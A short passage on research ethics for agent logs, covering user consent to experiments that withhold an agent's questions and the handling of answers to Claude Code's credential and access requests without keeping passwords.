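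Consent to logging may not cover everything a developer wants to do with the logs. For a related study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumer users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. An experiment that randomly withholds questions also changes how the product behaves, so users should know about it and be able to decline. Users' answers need particular care because 12% of Claude Code's stops were requests for credentials or access. A developer can judge whether such a question was useful by recording whether the user answered and whether the agent could then continue, without keeping the password.
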